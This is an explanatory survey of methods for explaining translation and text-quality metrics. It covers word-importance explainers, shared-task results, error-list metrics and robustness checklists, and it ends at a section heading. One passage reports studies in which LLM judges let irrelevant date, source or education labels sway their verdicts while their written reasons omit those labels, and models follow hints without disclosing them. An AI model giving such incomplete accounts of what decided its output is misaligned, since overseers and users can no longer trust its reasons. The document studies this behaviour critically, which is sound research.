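Importance scores are continuous, while human marks are usually yes or no, so most studies measure agreement by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Take a German translation of "Things became very complicated" with two errors. "Dingen" has the wrong case ending, and "bekamen" is the wrong verb. Suppose an explainer produces these scores, with higher numbers meaning more blame:

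| Word | Marked as an error | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Die | no | 0.1 |
| Dingen | yes | 0.3 |
| bekamen | yes | 0.6 |
| sehr | no | 0.2 |
| kompliziert | no | 0.4 |

The ROC curve plots the share of errors found against the share of correct words flagged as the threshold for calling a word an error drops. At 0.6, the explainer has found one of the two errors without a false alarm. At 0.4, it flags "kompliziert", one of the three correct words. At 0.3, it finds the second error. The curve is therefore at ½ for the first third of the horizontal axis and at 1 for the rest, which gives an area of ½ × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = 5/6, or 0.83.

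A quicker way to get the same number is to pair every error with every correct word and find the fraction of pairs in which the error has the higher score. This holds for five of the six pairs, the exception being "Dingen" against "kompliziert". Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a lower value means that the explainer tends to score correct words higher than errors.

Recall at top K is stricter. It uses only the K top-ranked words, where K is the number of errors. Here those words are "bekamen" and "kompliziert". Only one of them is an error, so the result is 0.5.

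Researchers calculate these values for each sentence and then average them, because importance scores from different sentences may not be comparable. AUC is undefined when a sentence has no errors, so the test excludes perfect translations. Leiter and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the right answer for these translations is also unclear.

### The first results, from 2021

Fomicheva and colleagues explained a TransQuest-type metric, a multilingual language model trained to predict sentence ratings, on translations into English that people had rated below 70 out of 100. For Romanian, attention reached an AUC of 0.79 and integrated gradients 0.75, compared with 0.88 for a model trained directly on word labels. The gap was wider for Estonian, where the respective scores were 0.65, 0.66 and 0.84. On all sentences with at least one error, LIME scored barely above chance, with 0.51 for Romanian,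 0.55 for Estonian and 0.52 for Nepali, while integrated gradients scored 0.73, 0.64 and 0.66.

The explanations still needed some word labels, because Fomicheva and colleagues used development data to choose the network layer with the best results. They also noticed that when the metric predicted low quality, the most important words tended to be rare. A metric that recognises errors would produce this pattern, since translation systems often get rare words wrong, but so would a metric that simply penalised rare words.

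The error marks in this study came from comparing each translation with a professionally corrected version, a method that can mark many correct words as errors. A shared task at the Eval4NLP workshop later that year provided better marks. Its annotators rated each translation and highlighted the words that explained their rating. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, give the example "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The professional had moved the date to the front, so the automatic comparison marked every word as wrong, while most of the annotators highlighted only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". Agreement between annotators on words in the translations ranged from 0.45 for Estonian–English to 0.67 for Romanian–English on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

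Six teams took part. These are the AUC values for errors in the translation:

| System | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto, attention trained on artificial word labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel, attention × norm | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| XMoverScore + SHAP (baseline) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| TransQuest + LIME (baseline) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

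These systems explain different metrics, so the table cannot show which explainer is best. Treviso and colleagues, who built the IST-Unbabel system, made a cleaner comparison by applying several methods to the same metric. The figures are AUC values on Romanian–English validation data:

| Method | Access | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × norm | Internals | 0.81 |
| Attention | Internals | 0.79 |
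| Gradient × attention output | Internals | 0.76 |
| Gradient × hidden states | Internals | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | Internals | 0.66 |
| Leaving out one word at a time | Inputs and outputs | 0.59 |
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | 0.59 |

Attention had an advantage over LIME because Treviso and colleagues could search the metric's 384 attention heads for those that best matched the human marks, and LIME offers no such choice. The attention method still did well on the official test data, which they had not used to choose heads. But because the heads were picked for their agreement with people, they are hardly independent evidence that the metric reasons as people do.

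The official ranking also had weaknesses. Annotators could not highlight a word missing from the translation, and a trivial slip counted as much as a serious error. Leiter and colleagues compared the ranking by average scores with one based on how often each system beat another on individual sentences. For recall on the German–Chinese source sentences, the two methods disagreed on the order of 38% of system pairs.

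### Deleting a wrong word does not repair the sentence

Fomicheva et al. and Leiter et al. attribute LIME's poor results to the way it removes words from the input, because removing a wrong word does not make a translation right. For example, deleting the wrong verb "bekamen" leaves "Die Dinge kompliziert", which has no verb. A metric may well score this lower than the original, which would suggest that "bekamen" improved the translation.

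In the SHAP example, "bekamen" got a contribution of 0, although a competent metric would surely have given the sentence more than 0.8 with "wurden" in its place. Both can be true because SHAP compares the wrong word with a gap, while a translator compares it with the right word. The explanation may therefore describe the metric accurately even though it doesn't match the translator's error mark.

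This may also be why LIME sometimes does worse than chance. Errors often fall on verbs and nouns, and removing one of those damages a sentence more than removing an article. After the change of sign, the article therefore gets a higher error score than the mistranslated noun. This is less of a problem in sentiment classification, where researchers often use these methods, because deleting "terrible" from a film review usually makes the review more positive.

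Leiter and colleagues describe another problem with explaining metrics that compare two texts. If LIME or SHAP hides words only in the translation, the baseline is an empty translation and a full reference, which should score badly. If it hides words in both, the baseline is two empty texts, which match perfectly. The same word can therefore seem helpful or harmful depending on which texts the researcher chose to explain.

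### From WMT 2022 to critical errors

The WMT 2022 shared task, part of the main annual machine translation conference, repeated the exercise with nine language pairs and barred teams from training on word labels. Three teams entered. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, replaced the length of the value vectors with the length of their gradient:

$$A_{\ell,h}\,\lVert \nabla_{V_{\ell,h}} \rVert_2$$

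Here $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ is the head. The gradient makes the explanation depend on the score as well as on the flow of information inside the network. This system came first on seven of the nine language pairs, although three of those leads were not statistically significant. The organisers' LIME baseline had lower recall at top K than random scores on four pairs.

In 2022, the winning team's system had a recall of 0.67 on Pashto–English and 0.37 on English–German. Random scores reached 0.61 on Pashto–English but only 0.12 on English–German, because it is easier to hit a wrong word by chance when a higher proportion of the words are wrong. The English–German result is therefore more impressive, even though its recall is lower.

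In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) explained two metrics that use a reference, COMET and UniTE (which reads all its input texts together). They compared the explanations with error spans that experts had marked in three language pairs. For UniTE, attention scaled by gradients worked best, with an average AUC of 0.66 when the metric was given only the source and 0.69 when it was also given a reference. For COMET, the best method was the similarity between each translated word and its closest match in the reference, with an average AUC of 0.68. Adding the source to that comparison did not help, and they suspect that COMET may in some cases largely ignore the source.

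They also tested whether explanations could expose errors that a metric overlooks. They used a program that corrupts text to make 2,610 faulty Chinese–English translations from correct ones, inserting negations, invented content, wrong names and wrong numbers. These critical errors were generally easier to locate from the explanations than the mostly minor ones in the expert data, with recall up to nearly 30% better for some types. Invented content was the easiest to find. The explanations for COMET had trouble with negations and wrong names and numbers, whereas those for UniTE identified them more often.

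Rei and colleagues attribute this difference to the architecture. COMET encodes each text separately, so two different numbers may get similar embeddings, whereas UniTE can compare the words directly through attention. They conclude that COMET does not penalise such local errors severely enough.

The conclusion is plausible and agrees with other studies of COMET's weaknesses, but the explanations alone cannot establish it. The similarity method compares embeddings and leaves out the final part of the network, which turns the sentence vectors into a score. That part could react to a difference that the similarity method misses. Rei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine this part. A missing highlight is a good reason to check the score for the corrupted sentence, which would show whether the metric missed the error.

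### The METEOR experiment

A 2022 experiment by Leiter and colleagues casts doubt on the whole design. They applied METEOR, a metric from the 2000s that mainly matches words or their stems with those in a reference, to the Eval4NLP data. The task supplied no references, so they generated them from the source sentences with the translation model M2M100. They then used SHAP to explain the METEOR scores and compared the result with the TransQuest and LIME baseline. "Correlation" below is the Pearson correlation between the metric's sentence scores and human ratings.

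| Language pair | METEOR + SHAP: AUC | METEOR: correlation | TransQuest + LIME: AUC | TransQuest: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Romanian–English | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Russian–German | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| German–Chinese | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

METEOR with SHAP located errors better than TransQuest in all four language pairs, with an average AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.53. But on Estonian–English and Romanian–English, where TransQuest had training data, METEOR's sentence scores were clearly worse. An even cruder version of METEOR used references translated word by word with a dictionary. On Romanian–English, its sentence scores had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.90 for TransQuest, but its explanations still reached an AUC of 0.75.

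Leiter and colleagues suggest that a simple metric may be easier to explain with SHAP. How METEOR responds to deletions probably matters too. If four of five words in a translation match the reference, precision is 4/5, and deleting the unmatched word raises it to 4/4 without lowering recall. The score rises, so the explainer treats the unmatched word as having lowered it. METEOR therefore largely avoids the problem that deletion causes elsewhere. The comparison also changed both the metric and the explainer, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Running LIME on METEOR and SHAP on TransQuest would have separated their effects.

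Whatever the cause, the metric that was better at rating sentences had explanations that agreed less with people. An explainer can score badly in this comparison because it misrepresents a good metric or accurately represents one that ignores errors. It can also score well by finding errors that had little influence on the metric. Agreement with human marks measures plausibility, and the METEOR result led Leiter and colleagues to call for separate tests of faithfulness.

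### Testing faithfulness

The most direct way to test an explainer is to apply it to a model whose workings are already known. In a linear model, each feature's contribution should equal its value multiplied by its weight, so an explainer that gives a different result is wrong.

An explainer can fail even on a trivial metric, depending on how it removes words. The imaginary metric that counts the letters in the first two words and divides by ten is an example. For "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", a faithful explanation gives 0.3 to "Die", 0.5 to "Dinge" and nothing to the rest. If an explainer deletes "Die", the first two words become "Dinge bekamen", with twelve letters, and the score rises from 0.8 to 1.2. The explainer would then give "Die" a contribution of −0.4. Replacing "Die" with a blank that keeps its place lowers the score to 0.5, which gives the correct contribution of 0.3.

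Researchers can sometimes infer what a complex model relies on. Leiter and colleagues cite an experiment with a network that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right more than 99% of the time, so the researchers assumed that it relied on the subject of the sentence and that an explainer should therefore rank the subject first. Fomicheva and colleagues took a similar approach to translation. They planted errors in human translations by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping random words, then trained a model to detect whether a sentence contained any. The model was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.97, and in its later layers the planted errors received more importance than other words. However, this kind of inference depends on the assumption about what the model uses. A random word is often out of place in English, so the model could have detected it without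 using the source.

For ordinary metrics, the usual test removes words in order of importance and watches the score. If $x^{(k)}$ is the text without its $k$ most important words, the area over the perturbation curve is the average drop:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea in tests on six language models. In its deletion test, removing the top-ranked tokens should make the score fall quickly, and its comprehensiveness test checks whether the model relied on them. Other versions remove the least important words first, which should change little, or keep only the most important words and check whether the prediction stays the same.

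These tests share some of LIME's problems. A text with several words missing is unlike anything the metric saw in training, so the score may fall because the text is broken, whichever words were removed. The tests also favour explainers that work by deletion, since those explainers already measure the effect of removing words. For a translation metric, it is unclear whether the score should rise or fall. If "bekamen" lowered the score, removing it should raise the score, but the gap may lower it again. Replacing suspected errors with corrections avoids the gap and is closer to what a translator wants to know, although someone has to write the corrections. A researcher can then correct the same number of less important errors in other copies of the text and see whether the score rises less.

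### Reward models and LLM judges

The successor to the Eval4NLP task moved to prompted language models. *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models* (2023) describes a part of the task that assessed the models' explanations, again for plausibility. Work on word importance has continued with reward models and LLM judges, often for a different purpose. A reward model gives one score to a whole response, so the language model being trained gets little information about which words affected the score. Importance scores can be used to spread the reward over the tokens.

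*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* illustrates this with SHAP on the response "I like apples", which has a reward of 2.1. The contributions of the three tokens add up to roughly that total. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a cheaper method, which replaces one token at a time with the padding token $\varnothing$ and measures the change in the reward:

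$$\mathcal{I}_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

Here $E$ is the sequence of token embeddings. A positive value means that the token helped. Padding preserves the token's position, which avoids the shift that led to misleading explanations of the letter counter, but it doesn't repair a mistake any more than deletion does. The reward model might still score a wrong figure in a calculation higher than an empty slot.

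*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies gradients to an LLM judge. It takes the probability that the judge will produce a particular verdict $z$ and multiplies the gradient for each token of the response by that token's embedding $e_t$:

$$b_t = \big(\nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, o, c)\big)^{\top} e_t$$

The judge also receives the prompt $x$, the response $o$ and further context $c$. A softmax function turns the token scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The shares are convenient for training but less informative as an explanation, because even a token that counted against the verdict gets a positive share, though a smaller one. The method requires access to the judge's gradients.

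Integrated gradients may not transfer well to large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the path from the zero baseline passes through inputs unlike any real text. In its experiments, importance was concentrated on the first few tokens and fell roughly exponentially after that, which reflects how these models distribute attention more than what the text says. *Jacobian Scopes* explains language models' predictions, not quality scores, but many reward models and LLM judges have the same architecture. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that summing the contributions of a model's components is purely observational and can give different results from intervening on them.

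Importance scores can also apply to units other than words. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for the items on a checklist that an LLM judge works through. This takes little computation when a response must pass every check, because a simple rule turns the checks into the verdict. If a response fails two of five checks, each failed check gets half of the blame and the other three get none. The attribution is faithful to that rule by construction, but it doesn't show why the judge decided that a particular check had failed.

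## Explanations that the metric writes itself

An LLM judge that works through a checklist shows which checks a response failed as well as giving a score. Many recent metrics similarly return separate scores for several qualities, a list of errors, or reasons in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to estimate afterwards how much each word contributed. How much this output explains depends on whether the metric calculates its score from it or merely produces it alongside.

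### Separate scores for separate qualities

BARTScore gets several scores from one language model by changing which text is the input and which is the output. Leiter and colleagues trace the idea to PRISM, a metric from 2020, and credit Yuan and colleagues with linking each direction to a named quality. DATScore later extended the idea with a multilingual model and more directions, and GPTScore did so by naming the quality in a prompt. To measure fluency, GPTScore gives a model one text with an instruction to rewrite it to be "more grammatical and well-written", then measures the probability the model assigns to the other text as the rewrite.

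The link between a direction and a quality is an interpretation, though. Suppose a multilingual model gives "bekamen" a probability of 0.01 in "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", where it would have given "wurden" 0.4. The natural log-probability is about 3.7 lower for "bekamen", which lowers the score. But "bekamen" is both a mistranslation and bad German, and the score doesn't separate the two problems, whether the total is called "fluency" or "factuality".

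Leiter and colleagues warn that the directions may not match the qualities, and that a model may not respond to the quality named in a prompt. Even when such scores are accurate, they explain little about a single text. A translator can learn from a low adequacy score that a translation conveys the meaning poorly, but not where the errors are. Averages over a dataset can be more useful because they may show which qualities tend to raise a metric's scores.

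### Scores computed from a list of errors

A list of errors is more specific. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare a text with a reference and write a report of up to five errors. Each entry gives the location, type and severity of the error, along with an explanation. A major error costs five points and a minor one costs one point, much as in the MQM scheme for human annotators:

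$$s = -(5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}})$$

"Die Dingen bekamen sehr kompliziert", the faulty translation of "Things became very complicated", can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the report lists these errors:

| Location | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingen | Grammar | Minor | −1 |
| bekamen | Mistranslation | Major | −5 |

The score is −6, and it would be −5 without the entry for "Dingen". SHAP estimates contributions by hiding words, but here the metric's own rule determines them, so the explanation of this step is faithful by construction.

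The score depends heavily on the severity labels. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) prompts GPT-4 to list translation errors, using three fixed examples and no reference translation. The prompt defines a major error as one that disrupts the flow but leaves the text understandable, and a critical error as one that inhibits comprehension. EAPrompt, a similar method that the paper describes, subtracts 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. If the model labelled "bekamen" critical instead of major, the total would fall from −6 to −26. The subtraction is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why the model chose one label over the other.

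In *TIGERScore* (2023), the model also decides the size of each penalty. For each error, it is prompted to give a location, a category, an explanation with a suggested correction, a severity and a deduction between 0.5 and 5 points. Two major errors can therefore receive different deductions, with no fixed rule to explain the difference.

*Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) adds an explanation to each error in the GEMBA-MQM prompt. This is useful for omissions, which leave no words in the translation to highlight. In one of the prompt's examples, the error span is empty and the explanation is that the German translation leaves out "the account holder".

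*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) combines a sentence score with error spans in one trained metric, which also categorises the errors. The score is not necessarily a sum over the spans. Unless it is, a reader cannot tell from the spans how much each error lowered the score.

### How an error gets onto the list

An early version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt had an error category for local conventions, such as currency and date formats. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 marked "Euros" as an error in "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros", a correct translation from Czech. Kocmi and Federmann guessed that it did so because the source text was Czech and the Czech Republic does not use euros, but said that firmer conclusions would need more investigation. The error list gives the category and word needed to calculate the penalty, but does not explain why GPT-3.5 marked the word as an error.

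Across 15 languages, 32% of the errors that the model marked fell into this category. When Kocmi and Federmann removed it from the prompt, about half of these errors moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. The number of terminology errors rose from about 17,000 to 290,000, although the translations were the same, so the errors that the metric lists depend partly on the categories in the prompt. The metric's accuracy at ranking translation systems barely changed on this data, from 78.6% to 78.4%, but it fell from 89.8% to 86.5% on public data from 2022.

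Xu and colleagues listed ten ways in which InstructScore's reports went wrong. One report located an error at "whole family loves reading", a phrase that appeared in the reference but not in the text being evaluated. In other reports, InstructScore marked correct wording as an error, reported the same error twice or gave the wrong severity, all of which change the score. A wrong location doesn't affect the score, which is calculated only from the number of errors and their severities.

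To improve the reports, Xu and colleagues sampled several for each text, had GPT-4 check them and trained the metric further on the best ones. Each report was scored by its number of correct fields. For example, a report of four errors has 16 fields, four per error. If one error is invented, all four of its fields are wrong, and if another error has the wrong location, one more field is wrong, which leaves 11 out of 16.

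Three human raters then assessed reports on 100 Chinese–English translations. The extra training raised the proportion of correct fields from 77.8% to 89.4%, and raised recall, which also counts the fields that the metric missed, from 82.4% to 85.6%. But the scores' rank correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.404 to 0.403, so a metric's accuracy at scoring is a poor guide to the accuracy of its explanations.

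These raters tested plausibility by judging whether the reports were right about the text. Leiter and colleagues list the lack of faithfulness tests as a limitation of error-span metrics in general. Correcting "bekamen" and running the metric again would be a useful test here too, since only this entry should disappear.

### Reasons in ordinary sentences

Many LLM judges give reasons without any arithmetic that links them to the score. *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models* reports a small human evaluation of such reasons, from the only two systems that submitted any. For each of 50 summaries, two annotators from the organisers' team chose the explanation they preferred. They also saw the source texts, human error marks and the systems' scores.

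One annotator preferred the first system's explanation in 27 cases and the other in 24. They agreed in 56% of cases. There is little sign that they shared a standard for a good explanation, because two people choosing independently, with choices split this evenly, would agree about half the time.

The organisers noticed that many explanations were vague. For example, "The summary has a good coherence and fluency" would suit almost any readable summary. Some were better, such as one that correctly pointed out that a summary kept repeating "Wimble is the son of Wimble". The annotators only chose between two explanations, so the experiment cannot show how often either one helped a reader understand a score.

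### Attaching an irrelevant label

A reason can be specific and still leave out what decided the verdict. Researchers can test for this by attaching a label that has no bearing on quality to one text, then moving it to the other. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. The judge had to choose the better text and give a brief reason. In one run, the prompt stated that the first text dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. The other run swapped the dates. Further labels attributed the texts to a human expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source.

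They report two rates. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of reasons that explicitly mention the label. They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but what they calculate is the difference between two selection rates:

$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{old, new})$$

On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. With source labels, Gemini's preference for the first story was 22 points stronger when that story was credited to a human and the other to a language model than when the labels were reversed. None of the models' explanations acknowledged the labels in any condition. They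 cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The difference between selection rates can understate how often a label matters. If 35 verdicts follow the newer date and 5 follow the older one, 40 have flipped but the difference is only 30 points. A 30-point shift therefore means the verdict followed the label in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. If GPT-4o's reasons had always named the deciding factor, at least 30% of them would have mentioned the date.

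The labels are sometimes relevant. A factual answer from 1950 may be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. This might justify some of the shift, but if so, the date or the expertise would have been a good reason to give.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's results for dates are the same as in the earlier paper, so this is not an independent replication. The table gives the shifts for the short stories in percentage points. Positive shifts favour the newer text or the educated author.

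| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The paper's title is too strong for the factual questions. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and the author's education in 76%, while Gemma 3 mentioned them in 46% and 58%. The date still shifted Qwen3's verdicts by 32 points and Gemma 3's by 37. Both judges therefore mentioned the date often enough to account for the shift, but the averages don't show whether they mentioned it for the pairs whose verdicts it changed. The other four judges never mentioned the date on these questions.

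Mentioning a factor does not prove that it influenced the verdict either. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. A reader of those reasons could easily conclude that ethnicity affected the verdicts much more than the shift suggests.

When the label was gender, the shifts ranged from about −6 to 4 points and none of the judges' reasons mentioned the label. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively insensitive to gender. The measure cannot fully support this conclusion, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. With only 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts. All six judges are now old, but anyone can run the same test on a newer one.

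### Labels on nearly equal summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, measured changes in the wording of the reasons instead of explicit mentions. They tested five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 comparisons each. Most experiments compared two summaries of the same document by the same language model. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the source. Tapwal and colleagues also swapped these labels, replaced them with uninformative badges or left them out.

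Without labels, Gemma 2 chose the first summary 540 times. It chose the first summary 1,000 times when the label attributed that summary to a language model, and 800 times after the labels were swapped. Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary every time under both arrangements. Showing labels changed the verdicts, but swapping them should have moved the preference to the second summary if the judges had followed what the labels meant. The results look more like a preference for the first summary that appears when the prompt contains labels.

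The evidence about the reasons is weaker. For pairs where the swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues compared the embeddings of the two reasons, $x$ and $y$, using the distance

$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}.$$

They report averages of about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. Under this formula, these values require a cosine similarity between −0.5 and −0.62, so the embeddings would have to point in largely opposite directions. That would be surprising, because both reasons support the same verdict on the same summaries. A second measure checked whether a reason's embedding was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. It reached about 0.43 for Mistral but stayed at or below 0.10 for three of the five judges. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

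Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes with quotations from the texts, then scores the summaries using only those notes, and finally ranks them. When the judges were told that the labels they had seen were false, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed with the ordinary prompt, but only 5% to 22% changed with the notes. Much of this stability came from ties, which made up more than 80% of the verdicts. A tie is usually the right verdict for nearly equal summaries, but such pairs can't show whether the judge would still detect a real difference.

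### Does silence prove that a reason is unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a written explanation can be accurate but incomplete. It compresses a computation spread across a whole network, so it has to leave things out.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this on multiple-choice questions, not on judges. Three small language models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a hint pointed to a different answer from the one the model had originally given. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time, which agrees with earlier studies. They then replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the models had been using it. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in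 one setting it changed in 60%.

They also sampled 128 reasoning texts per question. If $c$ out of $n$ texts mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen texts does is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 16 explanations and the professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. The chance hardly rose with more explanations when the hint was in the metadata or took the form of black squares next to the answers. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign that many of the explanations that left out the hint were merely incomplete. But if each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 is about 89%, while someone who reads only one would miss the hint 87% of the time.

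Their strongest evidence comes from splitting the hint's effect in two. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given the question $x$ and the reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\big].$$

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote when it had the hint. With the professor's hint, this effect was reliably different from zero for all three models, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore passed on part of the hint's influence to the answer and was not just a justification for an answer already chosen.

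A reader of that text still would not learn why the reasoning took the direction it did. The professor's opinion could lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which could then produce the answer. Every written step would have contributed to the answer, but none would mention the professor. Whether to call this text unfaithful or faithful but incomplete depends on how much of the process an explanation has to cover.

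The result about indirect effects gives little support to the reasons in the two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues. Their prompt lists the verdict before the reason, and a language model writes its output in order. A reason written after the verdict cannot have passed the label's influence on to the verdict, though it could still describe that influence correctly.

The argument about incompleteness does apply here, because the prompt asked for only a brief reason. A judge's verdict may have depended on both clarity and date, even if the reason mentioned only clarity. But the texts were equally clear in both runs, so clarity alone cannot explain why the verdict flipped. The reason may still be useful to a writer who wants to know what is good about an answer. Checking the judge for bias, however, requires knowing what the reason omits, and the label studies are convincing evidence against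 relying on such reasons for this purpose.

Researchers could test whether better reasons are possible by having judges write their reasoning first and then measuring its indirect effect on the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava recommend reporting such measurements alongside mention rates. Mentions are also hard to count accurately. The language model they used to detect mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though the tests they repeated on texts without any of the hint's words led to the same conclusions.

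### Many verdicts, one reason

The label tests use a pattern over many inputs to check explanations of single decisions. Someone who reads only that the first answer is clearer cannot tell whether its date affected the verdict. Swapping the dates for that pair and running the judge again could show that it did. The published rates support a more general statement about the judge, such as that its verdicts often depend on dates that its reasons omit. This is black-box model understanding, and it gives a reader grounds to doubt the judge's next reason.

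## Robustness tests that change the text and watch the score

The dates on two answers should not affect a judge's verdict, so if swapping them changes the verdict, the judge has a fault. Researchers have also altered the texts, mostly in ways that should lower the score, such as adding "not" or changing a number. Leiter and colleagues count such tests as explanations, although some of the researchers who ran them describe them only as tests of robustness. A tester always has to know whether and how the score should change, and the designs differ mainly in how the tester knows this.

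### Asking people how far the score should fall

A metric that agrees fairly well with human ratings overall may still miss particular errors. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) first compared 25 metrics with human ratings on six tasks, including translation, summarisation and image captioning. The ratings covered 18 criteria, such as fluency and coverage. Only 2 of the 271 correlations were above 0.5.

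They then wrote 34 templates, each a rule for changing a text in one respect. One template turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday", which should lower adequacy. Others misspell words, swap names or reorder the sentences of a summary. A few, such as writing "two hours" for "2 hours", should not change the score.

For a text $p$ and its altered version $\hat{p}$, the checklist compares the change in the human score $h$ with the change in the metric's score $f$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

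$$s = \big[h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\big] - \big[f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\big]$$

The human scores came from 15 computer science graduates with a background in language processing. For each template, they gave a penalty from 0 (no difference) to 10 (a drastic change). Sai and colleagues averaged the penalties, divided the average by 10 and subtracted the result from 1.

With invented numbers for the rain forecast, an average negation penalty of 8 lowers the human score from 1 to 0.2, a change of −0.8. If the metric's score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, a change of −0.05, the result is −0.8 − (−0.05) = −0.75. The minus sign means that the metric's score changed less than the human score. For "two hours", the human score should not change, so a metric whose score drops by 0.1 gets +0.1, which means that its score changed too much.

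The −0.75 depends on the metric's scale as well as its behaviour. If the metric were BERTScore with its English baseline of about 0.83, rescaling would turn 0.95 and 0.90 into about 0.71 and 0.41. The drop would then be 0.29 and the result −0.51, even though the metric and the sentence were the same. Leiter and colleagues warned in 2022 that a narrow range can make a metric look unresponsive. Sai and colleagues normalised all scores to the range 0 to 1, but this solves the problem only if the normalisation reflects the range a metric actually uses.

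The human figure is also an average for the template, so the formula uses the same expected drop for every sentence. Negating a forecast reverses its whole message, but negating a minor remark in a long sentence may do little harm. The annotators largely agreed about the templates, though. When Sai and colleagues repeatedly split the annotators into two random groups, the groups' average penalties had a rank correlation of 0.79.

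In translation, negations, antonyms, changed names and changed numbers lowered BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore far less than people thought they should. These three were among the best metrics in the first comparison. BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings, and MoverScore matches embeddings much as BERTScore does. In dialogue, no metric's score fell enough when the template replaced a reply with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?".

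The metrics also had different strengths. BLEURT and MoverScore responded correctly to jumbled words, but BERTScore did not. BERTScore handled numbers written as words better than BLEURT did. A single robustness score would hide these differences, which are useful when choosing a metric for a particular task.

### Comparing a translation with a damaged version

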